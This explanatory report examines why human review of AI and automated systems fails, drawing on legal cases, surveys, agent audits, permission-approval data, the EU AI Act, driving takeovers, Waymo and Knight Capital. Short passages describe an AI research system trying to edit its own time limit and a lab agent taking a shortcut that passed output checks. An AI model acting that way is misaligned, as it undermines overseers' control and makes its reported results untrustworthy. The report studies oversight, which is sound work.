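| Sullivan & Cromwell: verification of the AI's output | Nobody did it as the firm's rules required | Opposing lawyers |
| Sullivan & Cromwell: citation review | Unknown; possibly haste, a superficial check or reliance on the drafter | Opposing lawyers |
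| *Payne*: prosecutor's verification | No check | A Supreme Court justice |
| *Payne*: judge's approval of the order | Probably reliance on the prosecutor | A Supreme Court justice |
| Detroit: line-up | Checked resemblance, which the software had already selected for | The arrested man |
| Medicare: clinicians' review of denials | Disputed; critics suspect too little time or authority | Doctors, EFF and CMS |

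Time pressure has the least direct evidence of any explanation. Sullivan & Cromwell's motion was an emergency, and the Medicare companies are supposed to answer within three days, but nobody has shown that haste caused any particular error. In *Payne*, Leslie had months between the trial court's order and the appeal brief, and the brief still contained bad citations.

Reliance on an earlier reviewer is easier to see. The judge in Georgia started from the prosecutor's draft, and the contractor in Detroit started from a face that the software had chosen. Both were nominally second reviewers, but their mistakes were likely to match the earlier ones, which makes a second check much less useful.

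The remedies should therefore differ. If nobody checks, a firm can refuse to file a document until somebody has attached the cited page for every authority. This is harder to skip than an instruction to be careful, which Sullivan & Cromwell had already given its lawyers. Attaching the page would also help with superficial checks. If the second reviewer relies on the first, withholding the first answer will probably help more than extra training. The Georgia Supreme Court did this when it barred both sides from drafting the new order, and Detroit did something similar when it stopped treating a line-up held straight after a match as grounds for arrest.

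## Surveys, fieldwork and law on how review is done at work

In a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, two-thirds of employees who use AI said they had relied on its output without evaluating it, and 56% said it had led them to make mistakes in their work (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The respondents included more than 32,000 workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events* page. The accounting firm KPMG helped to fund the survey.

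The two-thirds figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes everyone who didn't answer "never" when the researchers asked how often they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". About 24% answered "rarely" and 42% "sometimes", "often" or "very often". An accountant who checked 499 AI outputs last year and skipped one would count. The question also covered every use of AI at work, so the unchecked output may have been a tax calculation or a lunch invitation.

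The figure for mistakes is just as hard to interpret, because it doesn't show how serious the mistakes were, whether anyone caught them, or how many the same people make without AI. In organisations that use AI, 58% of employees said it had improved the quality or accuracy of work and decisions, and 10% said it had reduced quality or accuracy.

Partial checking seems to be normal. On average, about half of the employees said they engage critically with AI always or most of the time, for instance by verifying its output before using it. About 5% said they never do.

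Gillespie and colleagues think people may have understated their careless use of AI, because they like to appear conscientious even in an anonymous survey. People also can't report AI errors they never noticed. Those under more strain at work reported more careless use, but the correlation was modest (0.31), and skipping checks may cause strain as well as result from it. The answers are also fairly old. The University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge* (2025) puts the survey between November 2024 and January 2025, when most of these employees were using chatbots.

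### What people say about particular tasks

Asking about particular tasks gives more detail than asking about general habits. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (2025), Lee, Sarkar and colleagues from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. They asked each person to describe three real examples and say whether they had done any critical thinking in each. Participants reported critical thinking in 555 of the 936 usable examples, or 59%.

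Critical thinking also included setting goals and rewording requests, so people didn't necessarily check 59% of the outputs. One teacher noticed that an AI picture about hand-washing had no soap dispensers and asked for a new picture. Of the 319 people, 114 described checking facts by comparing the output with an outside source, and 23 described checking sources the AI had cited. One of them, who was job-hunting, found that a role wasn't on the websites of the companies the AI had listed. Others may have made such checks without mentioning them.

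The 59% could be too high for ordinary work. Participants chose which tasks to describe, and the researchers had first shown them examples of critical thinking, such as verifying code, which may have reminded them of times they had thought critically.

In Lee and colleagues' study, people were less likely to report critical thinking when they were confident in the AI's ability to do the task, and more likely when they were confident in their own. This fits the idea that knowing the case helps protect a reviewer from missing the AI's errors. But checking less is sensible if the AI is good at the task, and the study didn't measure whether the outputs were right.

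The reasons people gave for not thinking critically included time pressure, a belief that it wasn't part of their job, and difficulty improving answers on unfamiliar subjects. Microsoft Research also reports that people seem to review output more critically when they think more is at stake. That is a good use of limited time if they judge the stakes correctly, but someone who doesn't check a figure for an internal memo may not foresee that a colleague will copy it into a contract.

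### Checking the work of AI agents

An AI agent takes a goal, plans the steps and carries them out with software tools, for instance by running code or editing files. It may make dozens of choices that a reviewer who reads only the final output won't see. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) describe how this affected a computational biology laboratory they studied for the research institute Data & Society. The scientists were testing whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex could do routine laboratory tasks acceptably.

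In one task, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The proper method is to calculate averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent's results were within the range the scientists had decided to accept, so it would have passed a check of the output alone. When the scientists audited the agent's steps afterwards, they found that it had used one fly to represent the whole group. That fly happened to move at about the average speed. With other flies, the same shortcut could have given a badly wrong answer.

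Audits like this can take longer than the task is worth. Passi and Singh cite a study in which five cooperating agents found the two cities farthest apart among those where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute. An agent can summarize what it did, but the summary may be incomplete or wrong, so the auditor still needs a record of its actions.

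Monitoring an agent while it works lets people stop it before later steps build on an error, but they need something they can check quickly. In another task, the agent had to work out when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher, whom Passi and Singh call Ryo, looked at a graph of the positions of the left and right front legs. A walking fly alternates its legs, so if one line doesn't rise as the other falls, something has gone wrong.

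Looking at the graph takes seconds and catches large errors, but it can miss small ones. The programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them without allowing for this will attach every label to the wrong video frame, and the graph will still look plausible. An automated test that the files line up would probably be more reliable than a person looking at the graph. The laboratory didn't watch its agents continuously, so this example is better evidence of what a monitor could look for than of how well people monitor agents in real time.

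People can also steer an agent by giving it instructions and limits before it starts. The scientists debated how much to tell it. A minimal prompt contained the goal, the data and the desired output, while a maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made code. In one small experiment, the agent did a little worse with the minimal prompt but cost more to run with the maximal one. An instruction to calculate an average for each fly might have prevented the one-fly shortcut, but someone would have had to foresee the shortcut. The scientists also worried that a very detailed prompt would do much of the agent's work for it, making it look more capable than other users would find it.

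Limits work best when the agent can't change them. Passi and Singh give the example of the AI Scientist, a system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024 to automate research. When its experiments ran past a time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster.

The laboratory study doesn't report what share of the agents' errors its scientists caught. They were also experts studying how agents fail, so they had more time and reason to examine the agents' steps than most people who use agents at work.

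### Approving an agent's requests

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's programming agent approve 97% of these requests.

A high approval rate doesn't prove that review is careless. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is dangerous. A perfect reviewer would refuse only that one and approve 99.9%. A reviewer who refused 30 of the 1,000 at random would approve 97%, but would have a 97% chance of approving the dangerous one. The approval rate mostly depends on how many requests deserve approval, and Anthropic says that most are probably safe and routine. Users also reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they don't approve everything, although some of them may have changed their minds about what they want.

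Studies that plant errors provide much better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company for a coding study, without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the tester was asked to approve a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. Auto mode, in which software decides whether each action is safe, blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

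Anthropic was arguing for making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in a test environment, and developers whose own files were at risk might have been more careful. Anthropic also doesn't report how often auto mode blocks safe commands, which is the equivalent of overcorrection. About 10% of sessions at one customer, the payroll company Gusto, included a block.

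The results also allow a calculation of what the testers would have added to the automatic check.

| | Auto mode blocked the command | Auto mode allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Auto mode missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers refused six (5%) of them. Using both checks on every command would have stopped 89.6% of the dangerous ones, compared with 89.0% for auto mode alone. The testers did worse on the commands that auto mode missed than on the others, which is the usual problem with a second reviewer. Having people review only some commands might work better, since they would be less tired of answering.

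Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is less convincing. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the system flagged more harmless sessions in auto mode, the percentage there would be lower even if serious harm were equally common.

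Many users turn off some or all permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a type of command. An employer that counts on its developers to approve each action should first check whether the requests are switched on. For high-stakes changes to live systems, Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves.

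### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses people for credit. Under Article 14, the provider, usually the system's developer, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the deployer, the organisation using the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 therefore covers human review and the first step of manual fallback, but it doesn't require anyone to be able to do the work once the system has stopped.

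Article 14 also mentions automation bias, and requires the provider to enable overseers to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system's output. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. They found nothing in the Act's legislative history to explain why it names only this one.

Awareness is a weak safeguard. In the experiments on warnings, most participants noticed that the AI made errors, but many still followed its bad advice. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the duty falls on the provider, although the bias occurs in the deployer's workplace. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but it can't stop an employer from giving a recruiter 300 applications to review in a morning.

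The duty will also be hard to enforce. If a recruiter rejects an applicant with a low software score, they may have deferred to the score or independently reached the same opinion, and there may be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards that accompany the Act to refer to current research on automation bias and to make both providers and deployers accountable. A standard could, for example, call for deployers to test reviewers with planted errors. Such tests can reveal a tendency to defer to the software across many decisions, even when nobody can prove bias in a single one.

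Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on a security camera to a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. However, EU or national lawmakers who consider this rule disproportionate can waive it for police, border, migration and asylum authorities, whose mistakes can lead to an arrest or a deportation. The second check may also add as little as the line-up in Detroit did if both people only compare the same two photos.

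These duties don't apply yet, so it is too early for evidence on whether Article 14 reduces harm. They were due to start for many systems on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, 2026). The National Law Review (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems used in areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028.

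### Whether mandatory review shifts the blame

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argues that rules like these can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that the evidence suggests people can't provide the oversight they require. In Green's view, the policies also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can say that a person checks every decision, and both the agency and the software's vendor can avoid responsibility when something goes wrong. Green proposes that agencies show that the algorithm is appropriate and the planned oversight works, then get public approval before using it.

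In a 2019 article, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the position of a human operator who is blamed for a failure they had little control over. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, and the operator can absorb blame that would otherwise fall on the technology and the organisation behind it. Passi and Singh apply the idea to users of AI agents, who may have a pause button but no way to tell when to press it.

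Green's claim that people can't do the job is too strong as a general rule. The child-welfare workers in Allegheny County corrected for many wrong scores, although reviewers in many experiments did badly. The claim that review legitimises flawed systems has some indirect support. In the Swiss experiment, letting people adjust a model's recommendations made them more willing to use the model but made their predictions slightly worse. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, 88% of employees wanted people to have at least half the say in managerial decisions such as hiring and pay rises, and only 2% preferred to leave these entirely to AI. An employer could satisfy many of the 88% by appointing a reviewer, even if that reviewer never changed a decision.

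Whether it is fair to blame a reviewer depends on their working conditions. Faas and colleagues cite four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over one's own actions (which exhaustion can weaken), and the motivation to do the job well. A clerk who has 15 seconds per file and can't reopen a case lacks at least the first two, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the job. The Detroit detectives' case is less clear, because the report on the match included a warning not to rely on it.

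Defenders of mandatory review can reply that, besides catching errors, it makes somebody answerable for the decision and can give the affected person someone to argue with. Suppose a benefits system stops a woman's payments because it has confused her with someone of the same name. She needs an official who can look at her documents and restart the payments. That official has an easier job than someone who checks decisions in advance, because the woman can point out the error and supply the missing information.

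Appeals also concentrate errors. Suppose 20 of 1,000 decisions are wrongful refusals, and half of those 20 people appeal, along with 5% of everyone else. The official will get 59 appeals, and about one in six will involve an error, compared with one in 50 of all decisions. That makes it easier to stay alert. But the other ten people who were wrongly refused never appeal, and those who do may go without money while they wait.

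Review before a decision doesn't automatically give the person affected a way to challenge it. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, points out that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the AI, although the person subject to the decision also needs room to understand and question it. An applicant may never learn that an AI was involved, or who approved its recommendation.

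A token reviewer could weaken people's right to contest a decision. Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, lets people demand human intervention in certain important decisions based solely on automated processing. An organisation might argue that a decision isn't solely automated because an employee clicked "approve". The EU's Court of Justice made this argument harder to make in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws heavily on the score.

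## Handing control to a person in time

The EU's AI Act will require that people can stop a high-risk AI system, but this prevents harm only if someone stops it soon enough. Stopping it in time is hardest when the system acts in real time, because a car keeps moving or trades keep going through while a person works out what has gone wrong.

A live handover has five stages:

1. The system, or something that monitors it, detects trouble.
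2. It alerts a person.
3. The person works out what is happening.
4. The person acts.
5. The action takes effect.

Harm can accumulate at every stage of a handover. Suppose an automated car is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph) towards roadworks it can't handle. The car takes one second to recognise the problem and sound an alarm. The driver then takes 2.7 seconds to touch the controls and another three to understand the new lane layout, and the brakes take half a second to slow the car noticeably. By then, the car has travelled 216 metres in 7.2 seconds.

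Sometimes the first two stages use up nearly all the time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* describes tests of two real cars in situations where their steering systems could not keep them in lane. One car's takeover request came an average of 0.56 seconds before the car left the lane, and the other's came 0.47 seconds before. A driver who waits for such a warning will almost always react too late.

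### How quickly drivers take over

Most research on handovers comes from driving simulators. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It measured the time from an alert or a visible hazard to when the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The average was 2.72 seconds, but averages for particular experimental conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

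Using a handheld device beforehand added 1.33 seconds to the time drivers needed to take over, in which a car travels 40 metres at motorway speed. Looking at something hands-free, such as a mounted screen, added only 0.29 seconds, so much of the delay seems to come from putting the device down and moving the hands back to the wheel. Drivers were also about a second faster the second time they had to take over, so practice may help. But the second attempt in these experiments usually came soon after the first, while someone with a reliable car might go months between takeovers.

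Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to respond when they had more time, so a slow response isn't necessarily a bad one. Some were probably checking the road before they acted.

The average is also a poor guide to how much time a car should give drivers to take over. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles and found that experiments often allow seven seconds, while the recommended times range from five to 15. They point out that a few drivers take much longer than average. In one experiment they cite, young drivers who had been reading took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79. If the times follow a log-normal curve, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 5% of these drivers would need more than seven seconds, nearly twice the average, and 0.8% would need more than ten. These shares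 might be lower in an emergency, because the situation in that experiment wasn't urgent.

Zhang and colleagues' averages leave out drivers who never responded, the most dangerous cases. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues cite 1,143 takeovers reported by four vehicle manufacturers, which took about 1.14 seconds on average, but those drivers were probably trained testers who were already watching the road.

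A more recent experiment suggests that the type of hazard can matter more than distraction. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, had 38 drivers take over in a simulator when either a pedestrian had walked into the road or a crashed vehicle was blocking a lane. Beforehand, the drivers had a conversation, did a memory task or had no extra task. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable with the pedestrian, while the conversation and the memory task had smaller effects. This agrees with the earlier finding that mental tasks matter little if the driver's hands are free.

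However, the researchers timed each manoeuvre from the driver's first action until the car was clear of the hazard. Avoiding a moving pedestrian may take longer than avoiding a parked wreck, even for an alert driver. The simulator also recorded the car's movements only once a second, so it could easily have missed a delay of a few tenths of a second.

### When a fast takeover is not a safe one

A driver can grab the wheel quickly without knowing what is on the road. The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) reports on 97 people who each made eight simulated motorway drives. The car drove itself for two to four minutes while they did things like reading a magazine or playing Tetris on a phone. The car then signalled them to take over because of roadworks or because a traffic jam had cleared.

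People using phones tended to take over faster than the others, but they often kept using the phone as they started to drive. Judged by takeover time alone, they would have seemed the best prepared. Some people took longer than the ten seconds that the rules for automated lane-keeping systems allow, in some cases because they were putting things away carefully. Participants also rarely checked their mirrors after being asked to take over. They mostly looked at the road and the speedometer, so they could have missed a motorcycle coming up behind.

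The instructions may explain some of this, because the researchers told people to take over as soon as they felt ready and safe, and didn't mention the ten-second limit. A carmaker could give clearer instructions, for example to put the phone down first. But the automated driving lasted only two to four minutes, and a driver who has been reading for an hour may find it harder to catch up.

Drivers also need time to regain physical control. *Evolution mechanism and progressive reshaping model of driving behaviors* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) recorded 15 drivers taking over and steering around an obstacle on a test rig. They hardly steered during the first second, tended to steer too far between about two and six seconds, and became steady only after that. The exact times are uncertain with so few drivers, but the overshoot is a good reason not to consider a handover finished when the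 driver first moves the wheel.

The best evidence from real roads is *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026). Wang and Zhou collected 16,446 recordings of drivers taking over from assistance systems that steer and control speed while the driver watches the road. In 2,031 of the cases they analysed, the car was gaining on the vehicle in front when the assistance switched off. For these cases, they measured the time to collision, which is how long the two vehicles would take to collide if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of them, it fell lower in the five seconds after the handover than it had been in the five seconds before. In takeovers that involved braking, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the handover.

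Drivers usually take over because a danger is growing, and the car might have come even closer if they hadn't, so this doesn't show that taking over made them less safe. About three-quarters of the 2,031 conflicts were over within five seconds. But a researcher who stopped measuring when the driver took control would often miss the most dangerous moment.

Waiting also forces the driver to brake harder. If the gap to a slower vehicle is *s* and the car is closing it at speed *v*, the driver must slow at a rate of at least *v*²/2*s* to avoid a collision. With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 metres a second, the required rate is 1.25 metres per second squared, which is gentle braking. It rises to 2.5 after two seconds of delay and to 5, which is hard braking, after three, so the third second adds twice as much as the first two together.

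The car may also fail to detect the danger. Wang and Zhou reviewed 323 safety-critical cases in which a car was rapidly approaching a vehicle ahead. In about 30% of them, the vehicle was visible on video, but the car's recorded data missed it, included it late or didn't match the video. The recordings don't show why. If the car's own system had the same gap, it couldn't have warned the driver, who would have had to notice the danger unaided.

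### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, published its report on the crash in 2019.

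The board found that the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but its software classified her at different moments as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, never as a pedestrian, and didn't correctly predict her path. With 1.2 seconds left, it calculated that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such situations, because false alarms could make it brake hard for no reason. The operator therefore heard an alert only 0.2 seconds before the impact, when the car was less than four metres away.

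The operator had been looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The board concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor supervision of its operators and failure to deal with automation complacency as contributing factors. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one, and the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking was off while Uber's system was driving.

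The operator was therefore the main protection against an error the car wasn't designed to handle by itself, and the car gave almost no warning. The job was also the kind of monitoring Bainbridge had warned about. An operator who watched the road throughout would probably have helped Herzberg, but an employer that relies on this needs to check that its operators are watching.

### The San Francisco blackout

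Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board, but their software can send remote staff a request for advice when it is uncertain what to do. This works well if only a few cars need help at once. On 20 December 2025, however, a blackout in San Francisco led many cars to send requests at about the same time.

A fire at a substation of the utility PG&E caused the blackout. According to Smart Cities Dive (2025), it began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked about two hours later, when around 130,000 customers had no power. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 successfully that day. But the cars sometimes asked a person to confirm that it was safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a spike in these requests created a backlog, so some cars waited too long for an answer and added to the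 congestion.

City officials described the consequences at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. Fortune reported at the time that Waymo had hundreds of cars in the city, so the 1,500 may include some cars more than once. In at least 63 cases, somebody had to retrieve the car in person. At least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. SFCTA doesn't say whether the delay harmed a patient.

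During the blackout, the surge in requests from cars also slowed Waymo's responses on its hotline for police and firefighters, which was one of the ways to fix the problem. In one case, the company took almost an hour to respond to the city. An organisation that uses the same staff for routine questions and emergencies may therefore lose both services at once.

Waymo paused its service on Saturday evening, hours after the blackout began, and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the company should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having trouble. He called the problem an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. An earlier pause would have kept empty cars from joining the jams, but it would also have left more people without a ride while some train stations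 were closed. Cars that had already stalled would still have needed help.

The order in which staff help robotaxis can matter as much as the number of staff. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, observes in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that some of the cars were blocking others. If ten cars are stuck behind one, answering the ten first frees none of them. Smith speculates that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays worse than a staff shortage alone would.

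Waymo has since given its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively, trained its hotline staff further, and introduced a system for handling the most urgent problems first. The extra information should shorten the queue by reducing confirmation requests, but it also means less human review. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how often staff would have told the car not to go, a figure Waymo's explanation doesn't include. If staff nearly always told the car to go, the requests caused delay for very little benefit.

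It is still unclear whether Waymo has enough staff for another emergency. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its cars had blocked traffic, how many remote operators it has per car, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Two weeks earlier, Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reported that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time and 3,000 vehicles worldwide, or one assistant for about 43 cars. If 1,500 cars needed help at once and all 70 assistants were available, each would have to handle about 21 cars.

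A ratio of one to 43 could be adequate on an ordinary day if the cars seldom request help. Outsiders would need to know how often the cars request it and how long a response takes to judge this. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about remote assistance, including how often people intervene. None disclosed how often, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

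Waymo's cars caused another jam on 4 July 2026. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens got stuck in heavy traffic after a fireworks display. Some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck, but there were no reports of injuries. The jam suggests that preparing for the last emergency isn't enough, though it doesn't show that the December changes failed, because the cause was a crowd rather than a power cut. San Francisco's mayor, Daniel Lurie, then asked California for statewide rules on robotaxis during emergencies and major events. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews.

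### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Unlike the cars in San Francisco, which did harm by stopping, software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroking firm, did harm because nobody stopped it. The software wasn't AI, but like many AI systems it acted much faster than people could follow. The US Securities and Exchange Commission set out what happened in its 2013 order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*.

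Knight had installed new trading code on seven of its eight servers, but a technician forgot the eighth. When the market opened on 1 August 2012, old code on that server began sending orders repeatedly because it no longer registered that they had been filled. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and $3.15 billion of sales it hadn't meant to make, and it lost more than $460 million.

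The handover went wrong at several stages. Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff didn't usually read them. Once trading began, the technology team tried to find the fault while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse because those servers then began running the old code too.

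Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, so every ten minutes of diagnosis cost roughly $100 million. These figures are approximate because the final loss also depended on the prices Knight got when it sold the shares. The staff could have limited the damage by stopping the orders before they looked for the cause. The commission found that Knight had no adequate procedures for such an incident and no automatic control that would block orders once the firm's exposure passed a set limit.

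Such a limit could have stopped Knight's orders faster than most people could have opened the right screen. Knight built up unwanted positions worth $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, an average of $148 million a minute. At that rate, a limit of $100 million would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds.

### Whether the system can stop safely

The value of an automatic stop depends on how much harm the system does while it is stopped. Let *r* be the harm per minute from a faulty system that keeps running, and *q* the harm per minute once it has stopped. If a person needs *T* minutes to take over effectively and there is no automatic stop, the harm is

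*r·T*.

If an automatic limit stops the system after *a* minutes, the harm is

*r·a + q·(T − a)*.

The limit therefore saves (*r* − *q*)·(*T* − *a*). If the stopped state is safe, *q* is zero and the harm no longer depends on how long the person takes, so a firm can let its staff investigate properly. If *q* is large, the person still has to hurry, and if *q* is greater than *r*, the stop increases the harm.

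At Knight, *r* was about $10 million a minute and *q* would have been fairly small, so a limit that acted within a minute could have prevented most of the loss. In the San Francisco blackout, many of the stalled cars could probably have crossed safely, as others did at thousands of dark junctions. For those stalled cars, *r* was low, but *q* rose as they blocked other traffic.

| System | What happens when it stops | Cost of a slow takeover after the stop |
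|---|---|---|
| Automated payments | Payments wait in a queue | Low for a few hours, higher once bills are overdue |
| Share trading | No new orders go out | Shares already bought may lose value |
| Robotaxi in a parking space | Passengers need another ride | Low |
| Robotaxi in a junction | Other traffic has to go around it | Rises as more vehicles get stuck |
| Aircraft autopilot | The aircraft keeps flying with nobody in control | Possibly fatal within minutes |

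The two robotaxi rows show that the same system can have a safe stopped state in one place and not in another. Smith has argued for a minimum standard for a safe stop under the international definitions of driving automation. In Smith's view, a car that pauses in a traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't, and waits for remote help, arguably can't handle its own failures. It still depends on a person in an office as its fallback.

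A system that can stop safely can do so automatically, without waiting for a person to act. *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* describes a simulated car in which the driver is allowed to sleep. When the car needs the driver, it raises the seat and sounds a warning for 30 seconds, then comes to a standstill. If the driver doesn't respond, the car doesn't keep driving with no one in control, though stopping on a busy motorway would be dangerous too.

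A good limit is based on a simple measure that the faulty part of the system doesn't calculate itself. Knight's software had stopped tracking which orders were complete, so it couldn't detect that it was sending too many, but a separate program that added up the firm's total exposure could have. A robotaxi company could set a limit on the number of cars waiting for help, or on the expected wait. Once the wait was longer than a car could safely stand still, the company's system would stop accepting new trips and send moving cars to places where they could park. Matthew Wansley, a law professor who co-wrote a paper on regulating robotaxis, wants companies to test their responses in simulated emergencies, which could show whether such a limit takes effect early enough.

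Limits also produce false alarms, and how many an organisation should accept depends on how much harm a needless stop does. If a limit saved Knight $440 million in one incident and each needless halt cost $1 million in lost business, the firm could accept up to 440 needless halts for each one that prevented such a loss. Uber's position in Tempe was harder, because a car that brakes suddenly for no reason may cause a crash behind it. That risk justified caution about automatic braking, but it didn't justify delaying the alert to the operator, since a false beep is merely annoying.

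Somebody also has to decide when the system may restart. Mistaken restarts, like those of the Michigan pipeline, would be less likely if a second person had to confirm the cause of the problem first. When the system is safe while stopped, there is time for this check.

Automatic limits work best against errors that quickly push a measurable number out of its normal range. An AI that wrongly refuses one benefit claim in 50 would stay within any sensible limit on refusals per day, so finding those errors still depends on review and appeals. Even the safest stop is only a temporary measure, because people have to do the system's work if it stays off for days.

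## Going back to manual work when the AI fails

Once an AI has stopped, manual fallback needs five things:

1. Enough staff to do the work at manual speed.
2. People who can still do it unaided.
3. Access to the data the AI was using.
4. A written procedure that says who switches to manual work, when and how.
5. Practice in following the procedure.

Staffing is a problem wherever AI lets the same people do more work. Suppose ten claims handlers can process 330 claims a day with AI and 120 without it, and 300 arrive each day. A one-day outage leaves 180 claims waiting. When the AI comes back, the team can clear only 30 extra claims a day, so catching up takes six days.

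### When several AI services fail at once

Many organisations plan to cope with an outage by switching to another company's AI. That plan would often have failed on 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok had overlapping outages. Ticong (2026) reports in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* that Claude and Grok began to fail at about 9:25 a.m. New York time and ChatGPT at 10:43. All three had problems for 93 minutes, and all were working again by 1:07 p.m. Some users of Google's Gemini also complained, though Google had not confirmed a widespread outage. Programming tools such as Claude Code and Codex also failed, as did the connection that other companies' software uses to reach Claude.

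If three services are each down 1% of the time and fail independently, all three will be down together for about 32 seconds a year. An overlap of 93 minutes suggests that they don't fail independently, but nobody has established a common cause. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, blamed an outage at its computing centre in Memphis and apologised to its "impacted compute partners". Anthropic, which makes Claude, may have been one of them. According to ITPro's *Outages at OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI should be a wake-up call*, Anthropic has a deal to rent all the capacity of a SpaceX data centre, but it blamed its own outage only on infrastructure problems. OpenAI blamed a routing error.

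Some people on X speculated that users of Claude and Grok had moved to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing is the only evidence for this, but any plan to switch providers has this weakness, because the backup may fail if everyone switches to it at once.

Even a weak correlation between two providers' outages greatly increases the time both are down. If each is down 1% of the time and their failures are independent, both will be down for about 53 minutes a year. If the correlation is 0.1, the formula used earlier for two reviewers gives nine and a half hours. A second provider still helps when only one company fails, but customers can't estimate the risk that both fail unless they know which data centres and networks the two share. Charlie Dai, an analyst at Forrester, told ITPro that AI companies need to be more open about this.

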